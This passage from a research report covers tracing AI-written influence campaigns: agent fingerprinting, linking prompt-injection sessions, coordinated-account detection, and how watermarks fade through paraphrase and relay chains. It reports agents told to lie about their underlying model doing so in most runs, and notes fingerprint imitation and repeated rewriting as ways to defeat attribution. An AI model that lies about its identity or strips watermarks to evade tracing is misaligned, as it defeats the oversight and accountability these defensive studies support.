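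The best evidence for this view comes from agents told to hide which model they run on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for AI agents that break into computers. One decoy met an agent's request only after the agent had written several plans and notices, which the researchers could compare with samples from known models. They told agents running on six models to give a false model name, and the agents did so in 92 percent of runs. A classifier that looked only at the prose still identified the right model 77 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when agents weren't told to lie.

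Investigators already use habits like these, as Anthropic did when it linked the Kenyan actor's batches of tweets by their size.

### Model, software and operator

An agent's model works inside a program called a harness, which gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The operator adds standing instructions. The model, the harness and the instructions each leave their own fingerprint, and a different set of people might share each one.

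| Fingerprint of | A habit that could reveal it | Who else would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | How the agent repairs a failed tool call | Every customer of that model |
| The harness | When it gives up on a slow request | Everyone who runs that software |
| The operator | Batch sizes, standing instructions, choice of targets | Anyone who copies the same set-up |

Pasquini and colleagues also fingerprinted harnesses. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so when an agent tries to log in with a shortened password, the way it was shortened shows which harness the agent runs in. The decoy also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the agent's side gave up. With these and similar clues, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 percent of runs. All four are popular products, so identifying the harness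 would rarely narrow the search to one operator. A harness that an influence firm had written for itself would be much more revealing.

The harness also affects the model's fingerprint. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, put a tracker on web pages and tried to recognise 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and pauses. For the most recognisable model, their classifier scored 96 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. But a classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on the same models in another. Training on both harnesses together raised the average to between 74 and 81 percent. An investigator therefore needs samples of each model in the suspect's harness or a similar one.

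*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing for an operator's fingerprint. It treats an agent as a model plus its standing instructions, and it separates naming the model from deciding whether two conversations came from the same hidden combination of model and instructions. A "detective" agent steers both conversations so that a shared topic isn't mistaken for a shared set-up. In the tap-water example, an investigator could talk to D and to another suspicious account and look for signs of the same instructions. A match would link the two accounts, but it wouldn't identify the marketing firm or show whether a person was steering either account.

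### How AgentTrace reads an agent's repairs

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, identify a model by making it fail and watching what it does next. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers search for strings that different models handle differently. Each model family splits text into tokens in its own way, and an odd string can fall awkwardly across the splits. One example is an ID number with an invisible character in the middle.
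2. They ask the agent to pass the string, unchanged, to a tool that accepts only correctly formatted input.
3. If the agent garbles the string, the tool returns an error. The agent tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
4. They record the first result and the order of the repairs. The agent might cut the string short, for example, or add the escape characters that the format requires.
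5. They compare this record with how each candidate model behaved in earlier trials, and choose the model most likely to have produced it.

The last step relies on how often one repair follows another. Suppose an agent shortens the string, shortens it again and then escapes it. In earlier trials, model X shortened first 80 percent of the time, followed one shortening with another 60 percent of the time, and followed a shortening with an escape 40 percent of the time. X would therefore produce this sequence with a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 19 percent. If the same figures for model Y are 20, 50 and 50 percent, the probability is 5 percent, so X is almost four times as likely as Y to produce it. AgentTrace combines such results over many strings, and adjusts for length so that one long series of retries doesn't dominate. A simple count of repairs couldn't distinguish this sequence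 from one in which the agent escaped first and then shortened twice.

Zhao and colleagues tested six models and told five of them to hide their identity and claim to be the sixth, GPT-4o. Random guessing would correctly identify a model about 17 percent of the time.

| Evidence used | Models identified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| How predictable each candidate model finds the text | 52.6% |
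| First error only | 66.8% |
| Repairs, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
| First error and repairs in order | 96.0% |

Order helps most with closely related models. The small and large versions of Llama 3 split text identically and make the same first errors, so the first error distinguishes them no better than chance. But the small version tends to keep shortening the string, while the large one more often escapes it and succeeds. With these repairs included, the method distinguished them 93 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure came from using 50 strings per decision, and it fell to 92.8 percent with ten strings and 65.2 percent with one.

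The style-based classifier failed because it mistook many of the disguised agents for GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the decoy result, where prose revealed the model despite similar orders to lie. The difference is probably how much the agents had to write. The decoy required several passages of free text and compared them with passages written for the same decoy, whereas an agent filling in a tool call has few words to choose. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished five vendors' models from their replies alone with 97 percent accuracy. Telling 15 models apart is harder, even with plenty of prose. Across their full set of models and tasks, behaviour alone identified the model correctly in only 45 to 54 percent of runs.

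AgentTrace needs more access than most investigators of influence campaigns have. The tester must be able to send strings to the agent and see its tool calls and the resulting errors. A platform that lets agents post through its own interface might have this access, but someone who has only D's post would not. Software that cleans up strings before they reach the tool would also remove some of the differences.

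AgentTrace identifies the model but gives no information about the operator, so it couldn't tell the marketing firm from a stranger using the same model.

### Newer models and unfamiliar ones

The models in the AgentTrace test were old by late 2026, and newer ones may copy awkward strings without trouble. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether behaviour identifies a model, using 24 models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave coding agents small tasks with a complication, such as written instructions that required lowercase text when a test supplied with the task required the original capitals. They recorded how the agents handled such conflicts, recovered from temporary failures and checked their own work. From these records they identified the right model 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the harness, so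 more capable models evidently still have recognisable habits.

These figures assume that the suspect's model is on the list of candidates. When Wang and colleagues kept only 16 models on the list and tested four others that were new to the system, it wrongly matched 12 to 15 percent of the samples from the new models to a listed one. It also correctly named the listed models only 71 to 76 percent of the time, because it could now answer "unknown" and sometimes did so for listed models. New models appear often enough that an investigator will regularly face one that isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing that a provider can tune one model to imitate another's fingerprint, which someone could use to frame a competitor.

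An investigator also needs to see enough behaviour. In the browsing test, the average score was 27 percent after 10 recorded events and 72 percent after 100. A persona that argues with people for six months would give an investigator far more evidence than an account that posts once and disappears.

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the agent that acted. If D retells C's translation, the post shows D's pauses and errors and none of A's habits. Fingerprints can therefore help trace a rewritten message to its source only if the investigator can observe A itself, or if the same firm runs several agents in the chain and they share that firm's habits.

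### Linking sessions to one campaign

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, look for shared habits of this kind. They study a company whose agents all send their traffic through one gateway. An attacker hides instructions in text that the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. The coding, customer-support and data-analysis agents each receive a different version. Each agent's own defences cover only one odd session, but the gateway handles all of them and could detect that they are similar.

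The method describes each session in three ways:

- Structure covers which tools the agent called, in what order, which calls failed, and what the agent tried after a failure.
- Timing covers the length of the session and the gaps between calls, along with the size of the data exchanged.
- Style covers short sequences of characters in the prompt, which capture punctuation, word endings and habits of phrasing.

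For every pair of sessions, it calculates a similarity for each description and combines them:

score = 0.6 × structure + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

If two sessions have similarities of 0.7 for structure, 0.9 for timing and 0.5 for style, their score is 0.42 + 0 + 0.20, or 0.62. Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations on labelled data, and timing was so uninformative that its best weight was zero. Pauses were the strongest clue in the browsing test, but the two results are compatible because a model's speed may help to identify the model without revealing who is behind the campaign.

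Their benchmark has 2,000 artificial sessions, of which 1,400 are innocent, 300 are isolated attacks and 300 belong to campaigns. The main result is an AUC of 0.82, which means that a random pair of sessions from the same campaign scores higher than a random pair from two different campaigns about 82 percent of the time. Chance would give 0.5. Detectors designed to judge one session at a time reached only 0.52 when adapted to this task, and language models acting as judges reached 0.51.

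The researchers then checked how much of the signal remained under other conditions:

| Condition | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| No evasion | 0.816 |
| The attacker varies one of the three kinds of feature | 0.816 |
| The attacker varies all three | 0.807 |
| The attacker knows which features the method uses (separate set of 800 sessions, 0.852 without evasion) | 0.833 |
| One attacker uses different styles, and different attackers share a style | 0.599 |
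| Sessions from two real agent frameworks, in controlled trials | 0.66 to 0.71 |

The evasion results are encouraging, but the AUC fell to 0.68 in earlier internal runs with stronger changes, which are reported in an appendix. None of the tests gave the attacker access to the method's scores. The style result is more worrying, because it suggests that much of the 0.82 came from giving each artificial attacker a consistent way of writing. Structure alone held up better in that test, at 0.69.

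All of this concerns prompt injection, so applying the method to influence campaigns is an inference. The method would work best where one vendor hosts many accounts. For example, the man in Bangladesh presumably produced sessions with a similar structure whichever of his Claude accounts he used. It would work less well for the tap-water chain if its agents used different vendors, because nobody would see all the sessions.

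### The problem of fifty million pairs

An AUC of 0.82 also doesn't measure how many innocent people the method would flag. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 sessions from one day, 20 of which belong to a campaign. Those sessions form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, pairs. Only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 of them consist of two campaign sessions. A test with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag about 500,000 of the other pairs, so even if it also flagged all 190, only about one in 2,600 flagged pairs would be correct.

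The vendor can improve this greatly by narrowing the search first. It might compare only sessions that produced posts about tap water in the same week:

| | All sessions | After narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 10,000 | 200 |
| Possible pairs | 49,995,000 | 19,900 |
| True pairs | 190 | 190 |
| Innocent pairs flagged at 1% | About 500,000 | About 197 |
| Flagged pairs that are real, if the test finds them all | 0.04% | 49% |

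This assumes that the filter keeps all 20 campaign sessions and that the false positive rate stays at 1 percent. The second assumption is optimistic because sessions on the same subject tend to look more alike.

The benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, of which 1,728 are true. Two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were true, as were five of the top 100. Two in 20 is more than a hundred times better than chance, but an analyst would still spend most of their time on false pairs. Park and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose what people review, after another filter has narrowed the list, and advise against using it to block anyone automatically.

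Looking for groups instead of pairs should also help, though less than it would if false alarms were independent, because false alarms cluster. Colleagues who use the same templates for the same job will match each other repeatedly, and Park and colleagues found that innocent sessions did form groups with a common style of work. If false alarms were independent, the chance that five particular innocent sessions would all match each other would be 0.01 to the tenth power, since five sessions form ten pairs, and the expected number of such groups among 10,000 sessions would be less than 0.01.

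### Detecting coordinated accounts

Outsiders can't see prompts or tool calls, but they can compare public posts. Detectors of coordinated accounts count how often two accounts share wording, links or timing. The counts need adjusting for volume, because two busy news channels will often match by chance. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) divides the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. Ten matches between channels with 100 and 400 posts give a pair score of 10 / √(100 × 400), or 0.05. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five highest pair scores.

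They tested these detectors on real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. They added artificial campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to this data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts, mixing invented stories with ten ordinary posts per channel per day.

| What the detector compares | AUC on campaigns with the matching habit | AUC on other campaigns |
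| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 when channels copy one text | 0.36 to 0.53 when each has its own wording |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when posts are hours apart |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one a day, with vaguer stories |

The detector for shared links was likewise perfect when the posts carried a common link and useless when they didn't. Comparing meanings did best, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. That makes it the most relevant method for relays, which may translate or completely reword a story but usually keep its claims.

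The detector's scores on the quiet campaigns look respectable, but it produced a poor list for an analyst to work through. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. For the harder quiet campaign, a threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels also flagged about 17 percent of ordinary ones. Channels that relay the same sources resemble each other even when nobody coordinates them, and the detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones.

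*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and a shared identity can also make independent people act alike. Tests that compare bots with randomly chosen users can therefore make a detector look more accurate than it is. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing bots with very active but innocent users, and testing detectors on events that came after the training data and on platforms it doesn't cover.

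Detection could get harder as ordinary accounts use AI too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which one language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. Those channels resembled each other about 40 times more than the real ones did, and the AUC for the comparison of meanings fell to about 0.6. Real platforms should be less uniform because they will have many models and many human writers.

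The simulation also included a case similar to the tap-water chain. Some ordinary channels that followed the campaign's channels began to retell its stories in their own words, although nobody had recruited them. The detector then flagged many of these channels as part of the campaign. If B, C and D belong to strangers, they could be flagged in the same way, and their posts alone might not be enough to clear them. An investigator would also have to establish who told the story first and which accounts each channel had been reading.

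## Whether a watermark survives paraphrase and relay by other agents

When agents retell a story in their own words, a watermark could help show where the story began, but only if enough of the pattern survives each agent's changes. Token-level watermarks, such as the green list and SynthID-Text, depend on exact wording, while sentence-level watermarks, such as SemStamp and AliMark, depend on meaning.

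### Copying, quotation, summary and translation

The watermarked article from the earlier example has 400 tokens. About 100 would be green by chance, but 200 are, so z is 11.5. If a relay copies the article word for word, z stays at 11.5, and a sentence-level watermark survives just as well.

Light editing does limited damage to a watermark. The colour of a token depends on the token before it, so replacing one token can also change the colour of the next. If an editor replaces 30 percent of the tokens at random, about 49 percent of the original adjacent pairs survive (0.7 × 0.7), and z falls to about 5.7, which is still above the usual threshold of 4. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that can fill in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right. In texts of about 300 tokens, the paper's watermark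 remained easy to detect until random edits had affected about 30 percent of the text.

A quotation keeps its watermark, but the words around it can hide the signal. If a relay quotes 100 tokens of the article in its own 400-token post, the quotation alone has a z-score of 5.8, but the whole post has only 2.9. A detector can look for the stretch of text with the highest score, a method called WinMax that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in a follow-up to their original paper. But each stretch tested is another chance for a false alarm. A 400-token post contains 301 overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, so a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 per stretch could rise to almost 1 percent for the post.

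Deleting sentences weakens SemStamp more, because the sentence after each gap has a new predecessor. When Li and colleagues deleted 20 percent of sentences at random, the share of SemStamp texts they detected fell from 91 percent to about 50 percent, at a 5 percent false positive rate. Their own method, AliMark, lost less. Quoting an unbroken passage should reduce detection less than random deletion does, since only the passage's first sentence loses its predecessor.

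A summary shortens the text as well as rewording it. If agent B reduces the article to 100 tokens and the summary keeps 40 percent of the original surplus rate of green tokens, the z-score is only 2.3. The summary also merges some sentences and drops others, and sentence-level watermarks handle these changes worst.

Translation probably destroys a token-level watermark, because Agent C's model chooses nearly every token afresh in another language and keeps only names, numbers and a few shared words. A sentence-level watermark could survive in principle if the program that measures meaning gives a sentence and its translation nearly the same numbers. Li and colleagues tested only rewriting within one language, so their results don't show whether the watermark survives translation.

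Researchers more often test back-translation, which returns the text to its original language and restores some of the original words. Gloaguen and colleagues translated English texts into Chinese and back, and separately paraphrased them. Both made the watermark harder to detect, though using longer texts partly offset this. These results don't apply directly to C's one-way translation, which should leave less of a token-level watermark.

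### How the signal fades along a chain

Suppose, for illustration, that each relay keeps 40 percent of the surplus green tokens and leaves the length at 400 tokens. The surplus falls from 100 to 40, then 16, then 6.4, and z falls from 11.5 to 4.6, 1.8 and 0.7. In the tap-water example, the test would just detect the original vendor's watermark in B's summary but would miss it in C's and D's posts. These assumptions favor detection, because B shortens the text and C translates it.

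More text can compensate for a weaker watermark. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and e is the surplus of green tokens as a share of all tokens, the test needs 3/e² tokens to reach a z of 4. That is about 1,900 tokens after two relays, when e is 0.04, and about 11,700 after three, when e is 0.016.

In practice, the first rewrite removes a much larger share of the surplus than later ones do. In *Chainwash*, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) generated 1,605 watermarked texts of about 300 tokens and had four small open-weight models rewrite each text up to five times, in five different styles. On average, 26 percent of the surplus remained after one rewrite, 19 percent after two and 15 percent after three, before levelling off at around 14 percent. The table applies those shares to the 400-token article.

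| Relays | z if each keeps 40% | Tokens needed for z = 4 | z with the measured shares | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.5 | 48 | 11.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 300 | 3.0 | 720 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1,900 | 2.2 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 11,700 | 1.8 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 458,000 | 1.6 | 2,600 |

On these figures, the first relay damages the watermark more than assumed, and later relays damage it much less. This would help investigators, because 2,600 tokens is only six or seven articles.

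But the 14 percent may not come from the watermark. Ameen and colleagues didn't put unwatermarked texts through the same rewriting, so the rewriting models may just favour words that are green under this key. If so, an investigator could also get a z of 4 from 2,600 tokens of unwatermarked text rewritten by the same models. Any test of long relay chains needs this comparison before anyone uses it to accuse a vendor's customer.

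### What the paraphrase tests found

Paraphrase has been the standard test since 2023, when Krishna and colleagues released DIPPER, a model that rewrites several sentences at a time. Later studies differ widely on how much of a token-level watermark survives. The tests below all include green-list watermarks. *OpenMarkX* (2025) also tested a second kind, and the range reported for it covers both. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, paraphrased each text up to eight times. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Overlap*, mainly studied what happens when two watermarks overlap in the same text.

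| Test | False positive rate | Detected after one paraphrase or rewrite | Detected after several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 1% | 0–1% | Not tested |
| Ameen and colleagues | 5% | 14–41% | Low teens on average, after five |
| *OpenMarkX* | 1% | 25–32% | 12–17%, after three |
| Mansouri and colleagues, standard z-score | 1% | 42% | 24%, after eight |
| Luo and colleagues | 1% | 72% | Fell further |

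The choice of paraphraser probably matters most to the spread in results, because a paraphraser that keeps most of the original phrases keeps most of the watermark. The studies also set their watermarks to different strengths. Text length doesn't explain the spread, since Luo and colleagues used texts of at most 128 tokens and still detected the watermark more often than Mansouri and colleagues did in a study whose main tests used 1,500 tokens. An investigator rarely knows which model a relay used or what its instructions were, so there is no single survival rate to put into the calculation.

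The result for SynthID-Text matters most because Google and Anthropic use versions of it. Li and colleagues detected the watermark in every text before paraphrasing. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts once, they detected it in none of those based on book passages and 3.4 percent of those based on web pages, at a 1 percent false positive rate. The watermarked model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so production systems may do better. Still, relying on the current watermarks after even one thorough paraphrase would be unwise.

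Sentence-level watermarks did better. These are the results for the texts based on book passages, again at a 1 percent false positive rate:

| Watermark | Before | After sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | After paraphrase of the whole text by GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| SemStamp | 91% | 66% | 17% |
| AliMark | 100% | 94% | 60% |

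SemStamp's large drop in the last column comes mainly from changes to sentence boundaries. In a sample of 500 texts, most of GPT-3.5's paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the original. AliMark's detector can undo such changes, but only one at a time. Its detection rate on web text was 36 percent after the GPT-3.5 paraphrase.

AliMark needed 64 drafts of each sentence to get these results. With eight drafts, the share of book passages it detected after the GPT-3.5 paraphrase fell from 67 to 30 percent, at a 5 percent false positive rate. A vendor would have to pay for the extra drafts on every customer's texts to trace the few texts that belong to campaigns.

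### Detectors that look for what is left

Mansouri and colleagues kept the ordinary green-list watermark and improved the detector. Paraphrasers change some passages more than others, so parts of a text can keep a strong signal even when its overall score is low. Their detector examines overlapping stretches of about 50 tokens and records features such as how the scores vary and how long the runs of green tokens are. A fuller version also paraphrases the text again and measures how stable the pattern is.

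| Detector, at a 1% false positive rate | After one paraphrase | After three | After eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard z-score | 42% | 35% | 24% |
| Features of short stretches | 65% | 55% | 43% |
| The same, plus stability under further paraphrasing | 84% | 76% | 64% |

A better detector can evidently recover a lot of signal that a simple count misses, and it works on text that vendors have already watermarked. But the last row is probably too optimistic for an investigation, because the further paraphrases in the experiments continued the same chain, usually with the same model that had already rewritten the text. After one paraphrase by Gemma, the full detector had an AUC of 84 percent, compared with 96 percent for Mistral, the main paraphraser. The standard z-score had an AUC of only 57 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

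A false positive rate of 1 percent is also too high to support an accusation. Each test set contained about 300 passages by people, so 1 percent means three false alarms. The test sets were too small to show what would happen at the rate of 3 in 100,000 used in the earlier example.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) puts the signal in the model's internal activity instead of its word choices. While the model writes, a program adds a small fixed set of numbers, the signature, to the activity in one of its layers, which slightly changes the text. The detector runs the finished text through the same model and looks for traces of those numbers. With two possible signatures, it identified the right one 99.1 percent of the time, and 89.3 percent of the time after DIPPER paraphrased the text once.

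Guessing would be right half the time in that test, and a vendor with a million accounts would face a much harder task. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run the detector, so a newspaper would again depend on the vendor. Ardoin and colleagues didn't test repeated translation, so it's unknown whether the signature would survive C and D.

### Why unlimited rewriting defeats any watermark

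*CORE-BREW* (2026) proposes a more robust token-level watermark meant to survive moderate edits, but concedes that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most such watermarks, including its own. A more general argument by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) suggests that no design can avoid this limit.

A useful watermark must be absent from nearly all the good texts that someone could write on a subject, or the detector's false positives would constantly flag innocent people. If a rewriter can make small changes to a text, recognise when a change has spoiled it, and reach any other good version through a series of such changes, then after enough changes the text is close to a random choice from all the good versions. Nearly all of those have no watermark, so the result almost certainly has none either, whether or not the rewriter knows the key.

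This applies to sentence-level watermarks too, since many different sets of sentences can make the same case. In the tap-water story, D must keep the claim that the water is making children ill, but can choose its own anecdotes, order and emphasis.

The impossibility argument leaves open how many changes are needed to remove a watermark, and it assumes that the rewriter can judge quality well. Most relays aren't trying to remove anything. A stranger's agent may make just one quick summary, which leaves some of the signal. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee that a watermark will survive a determined operator, but experiments are needed to show whether it survives an ordinary chain of relays.

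### Why investigators must link posts before pooling them

Testing a campaign's posts together, as with the ten short posts in the earlier example, can also restore a signal that relays have weakened. When the amount of text quadruples, the surplus of green tokens quadruples but the random variation only doubles, so z doubles. Under the 40 percent assumption, the test would need 1,900 tokens after two relays, or about 63 posts of 30 tokens each, and about 390 such posts after three.

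The pooled posts have to come from the same campaign. If half the text comes from unrelated residents who are worried about their water, the surplus share after two relays falls from 0.04 to 0.02, and the test needs 7,500 tokens instead of 1,900. Investigators therefore have to link the accounts first, using evidence such as shared servers or posting times rather than the watermark scores themselves.

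Pooling near-copies adds little, because a sound test counts repeated wording only once, even if 60 accounts post the same sentence. Pooling works best with independently worded posts that all derive from one vendor's text, which a chain of relays may produce. If the operator used three vendors for the original stories, each vendor's watermark will be in only part of the pool.

Even a strong pooled result would show only that one vendor's model contributed to the linked posts. It wouldn't show which posts the campaign's own agents wrote and which came from strangers who were repeating the story.

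### When a relay adds its own watermark

So far, the relays in this example have used unwatermarked models. As more vendors watermark their output, a relay will often weaken the old watermark and add a new one. Luo and colleagues tested this on texts with a weak green-list watermark. A model paraphrased the texts, or translated them into French and back, sometimes adding a watermark with a different key. The false positive rate was 1 percent.

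| What happened to the text | First watermark detected | Second watermark detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.9% | None added |
| Paraphrase, no second watermark | 71.7% | None added |
| Paraphrase with a weak second watermark | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Paraphrase with a strong second watermark | 4.1% | 97.4% |
| French and back, no second watermark | 44.8% | None added |
| French and back with a strong second watermark | 28.5% | 69.5% |

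A strong second watermark mostly replaced the first, so detectors would usually point to the last writer's vendor. Detectors found a weak second watermark less often than the original. The strong setting multiplied the weight of each green word by about 150, which is probably more than a vendor concerned about quality would choose. A short post might therefore show either watermark clearly, or neither.

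In the tap-water example, suppose the marketing firm used Claude and D runs on another vendor's watermarked model. D's vendor would probably detect its watermark in the final post, and Anthropic would probably find nothing. An investigator who treated this as evidence of the campaign's origin would suspect the wrong company's customers. If D also ran on Claude and both texts were watermarked with the same key, Anthropic's detector would give a positive result, but D's fresh watermark would be enough to explain it, so the result wouldn't help identify the firm.

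*Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, suggests putting different watermarks in different parts of a document, such as the title and the main text. That could help when several models contribute to one report, but not if D rewrites everything.

The last writer's watermark can still help investigators work backwards through vendors' logs, because it shows which vendor to ask first. The copy of C's translation in D's vendor's logs may carry a watermark that identifies the next vendor to ask. If every vendor marks its output and keeps its logs, investigators could work back to A even if no watermark survives a rewrite. But one missing log or unmarked model could stop the search.

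### Searching stored outputs for similar meaning

A vendor could also skip the watermark and compare a suspicious post with everything its models have written. Searching for exact words fails once a relay has reworded the text, but searching by meaning may still find the original. Krishna and colleagues proposed this kind of retrieval to counter their own paraphraser, and called it "an effective defense" in the title of their 2023 paper.

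The vendor uses a program to turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an investigator submits D's post, the vendor converts it the same way and looks for the closest lists in its records. If one of them matches the firm's original story, the record shows the account and the time, which today's watermarks do not.

Meaning seems to outlast the watermark. Ameen and colleagues found that after five rewrites, the average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.86, where 1 means identical, although about 86 percent of the watermark's surplus had gone. But Mansouri and colleagues, using a different measure, found that similarity fell from 0.92 after one paraphrase to 0.68 after eight. Texts by different people about the same event can also be very similar, so a high score doesn't prove that one text came from the other.

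False matches would be a serious problem at a vendor's scale. If unrelated texts matched by chance only once in a million comparisons, a search of a billion stored outputs would still return about 1,000 false matches. Limiting the search to the week before the post would help, but if the tap-water story was already spreading, that week would contain many honest questions and summaries about it. A distinctive false detail, such as an invented clinic or a doctor's name, would narrow the results much more than the general claim.

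Storage is comparatively cheap, since a billion outputs take up about 3 terabytes if each is stored as 768 four-byte numbers. Privacy is the larger problem, because the vendor would have to keep a searchable record of what its models wrote for everyone, including customers it had promised to keep no records of. Storing the numbers without the text would reduce the exposure, but the vendor could still find out which accounts had written about a given subject.

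The search also covers only one vendor's records. D's vendor would find D's post, C's vendor would find the translation, and each might take its own customer for the source. Comparing times across vendors could show which stored text came first, but someone outside their records might have written the story earlier.

### Which chains a watermark can serve

A watermark works well when the campaign's own model writes the words that readers see, as with LKM. If Claude's watermark had existed in 2025, each article would have carried a fresh one, however many times the agency had rewritten it. Accounts that copied the articles word for word, or quoted them at length, would have spread the watermark further.

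Today's token-level watermarks may or may not survive one paraphrase of a long article. Better detectors, sentence-level designs or a pool of linked articles may recover the signal, but this would only give investigators a lead to check. A watermark from the first model is very unlikely to help trace a single short post whose message has been summarized, translated and retold, as in the tap-water chain.

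These judgements rest on tests that only loosely resemble relaying by agents. Ameen and colleagues used the same model and style throughout each chain. Mansouri and colleagues also alternated two paraphrasers, and their detector still reached an AUC of about 91 percent. Both studies instructed the models to preserve the meaning. An agent on a social network may instead combine three posts, add an opinion and drop half the facts, which would probably remove more of the watermark than the tests suggest. It may also paste a paragraph unchanged, and the watermark would then survive any number of relays that did the same.

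## Whether a message can be traced when no intermediary kept a record

Suppose the relays in the tap-water story kept no signed logs, their vendors kept no records, and no watermark survived the rewriting. An investigator could still see which accounts posted the story and which accounts follow each other. Mathematicians have calculated how much this information narrows down the origin, and other researchers have studied what survives of a text as language models retell it.

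### Counting the ways a story could have spread

In *Rumors in a Network*, Shah and Zaman (2009) considered an investigator who must name the most likely origin of a rumour. The investigator knows the network and which of its members have heard the rumour, but not when they heard it. In the model, everyone who has heard the rumour passes it to each neighbour after a random delay, with the same average delay on every link, and nobody forgets it.

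The method scores each candidate by its rumour centrality. This is the number of different orders in which the rumour could have reached everyone if that candidate had started it. For a tree, which is a network without loops, the score is

R(v) = N! / (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_N)

N is the number of accounts that have the story, and v is the candidate. Each T is the size of one account's branch, meaning that account plus all those that could have received the story only through it.

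In a network of five accounts, account 1 has links to 2 and 3, and account 2 also has links to 4 and 5. If account 1 started the story, the branch sizes are 5 for account 1, 3 for account 2 and 1 for each of the others. Dividing 5! by the product of the branch sizes gives 120 / 15 = 8 possible orders in which the story could have reached the accounts.

| Candidate | Branch sizes | Possible orders | Probability |
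| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account 1 | 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 29% |
| Account 2 | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 43% |
| Account 3 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 7% |
| Account 4 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 11% |
| Account 5 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 11% |

The probabilities assume that any account was equally likely to start the story and that all accounts have the same number of links in the wider network. Every possible order is then equally likely. Account 2 is the best guess, but the chance that it started the story is less than half.

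The method favours accounts in the middle, which is a problem for the tap-water chain. The story could have spread along the line from A to D in one order each if it started with A or D, and three orders each if it started with B or C. The method would therefore pick B or C, and give the real originator a one-in-eight chance.

### How often the best guess is right

When a story spreads along a long line of accounts, the best guess at its source is the middle account of those it has reached. That guess is right only if the story has travelled about equally far in both directions. Once it has travelled about 100 accounts each way, the chance of identifying the source is about 6 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as the story spreads.

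Branches help because the investigator can compare how far the story has spread in several directions. If every account in a tree has three links, the chance of naming the source settles at 25 percent, however many accounts the story reaches. In *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, Shah and Zaman (2011) calculated the chance for any number of links. It is about 27 percent with four, and approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 31 percent, as the number grows. It doesn't go higher because a branch that happens to get the story first has more accounts to pass it on, so the spread can become lopsided around the true source.

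When the method names the wrong account, that account tends to be close to the source. With three links per account, the 2011 result implies that the chance of naming the kth account to have the story is k / 2^(k+1). That is 25 percent for the source, 25 percent for the next account, then 19, 13 and 8 percent. The method therefore names one of the first five accounts 89 percent of the time, even if the story has reached a million. That is useful for choosing whom to investigate, but three times in four the named account would belong to someone who only passed the story on.

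Real networks have loops, which make exact answers rarer. When Shah and Zaman simulated rumours that reached 400 members, a version of the method found the exact source 16 percent of the time on an artificial "small-world" network and 3 percent of the time on a map of the US power grid. Most misses were within a few links of the source. Rumours on social media may also break the rule that the source is near the middle. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes reconstructions of Twitter rumours about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election in which the starting account could lie away from the centre. This would happen if an obscure account posted a story and a popular one then picked it up, as the people behind many influence campaigns hope.

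### Times, observers and repeated messages

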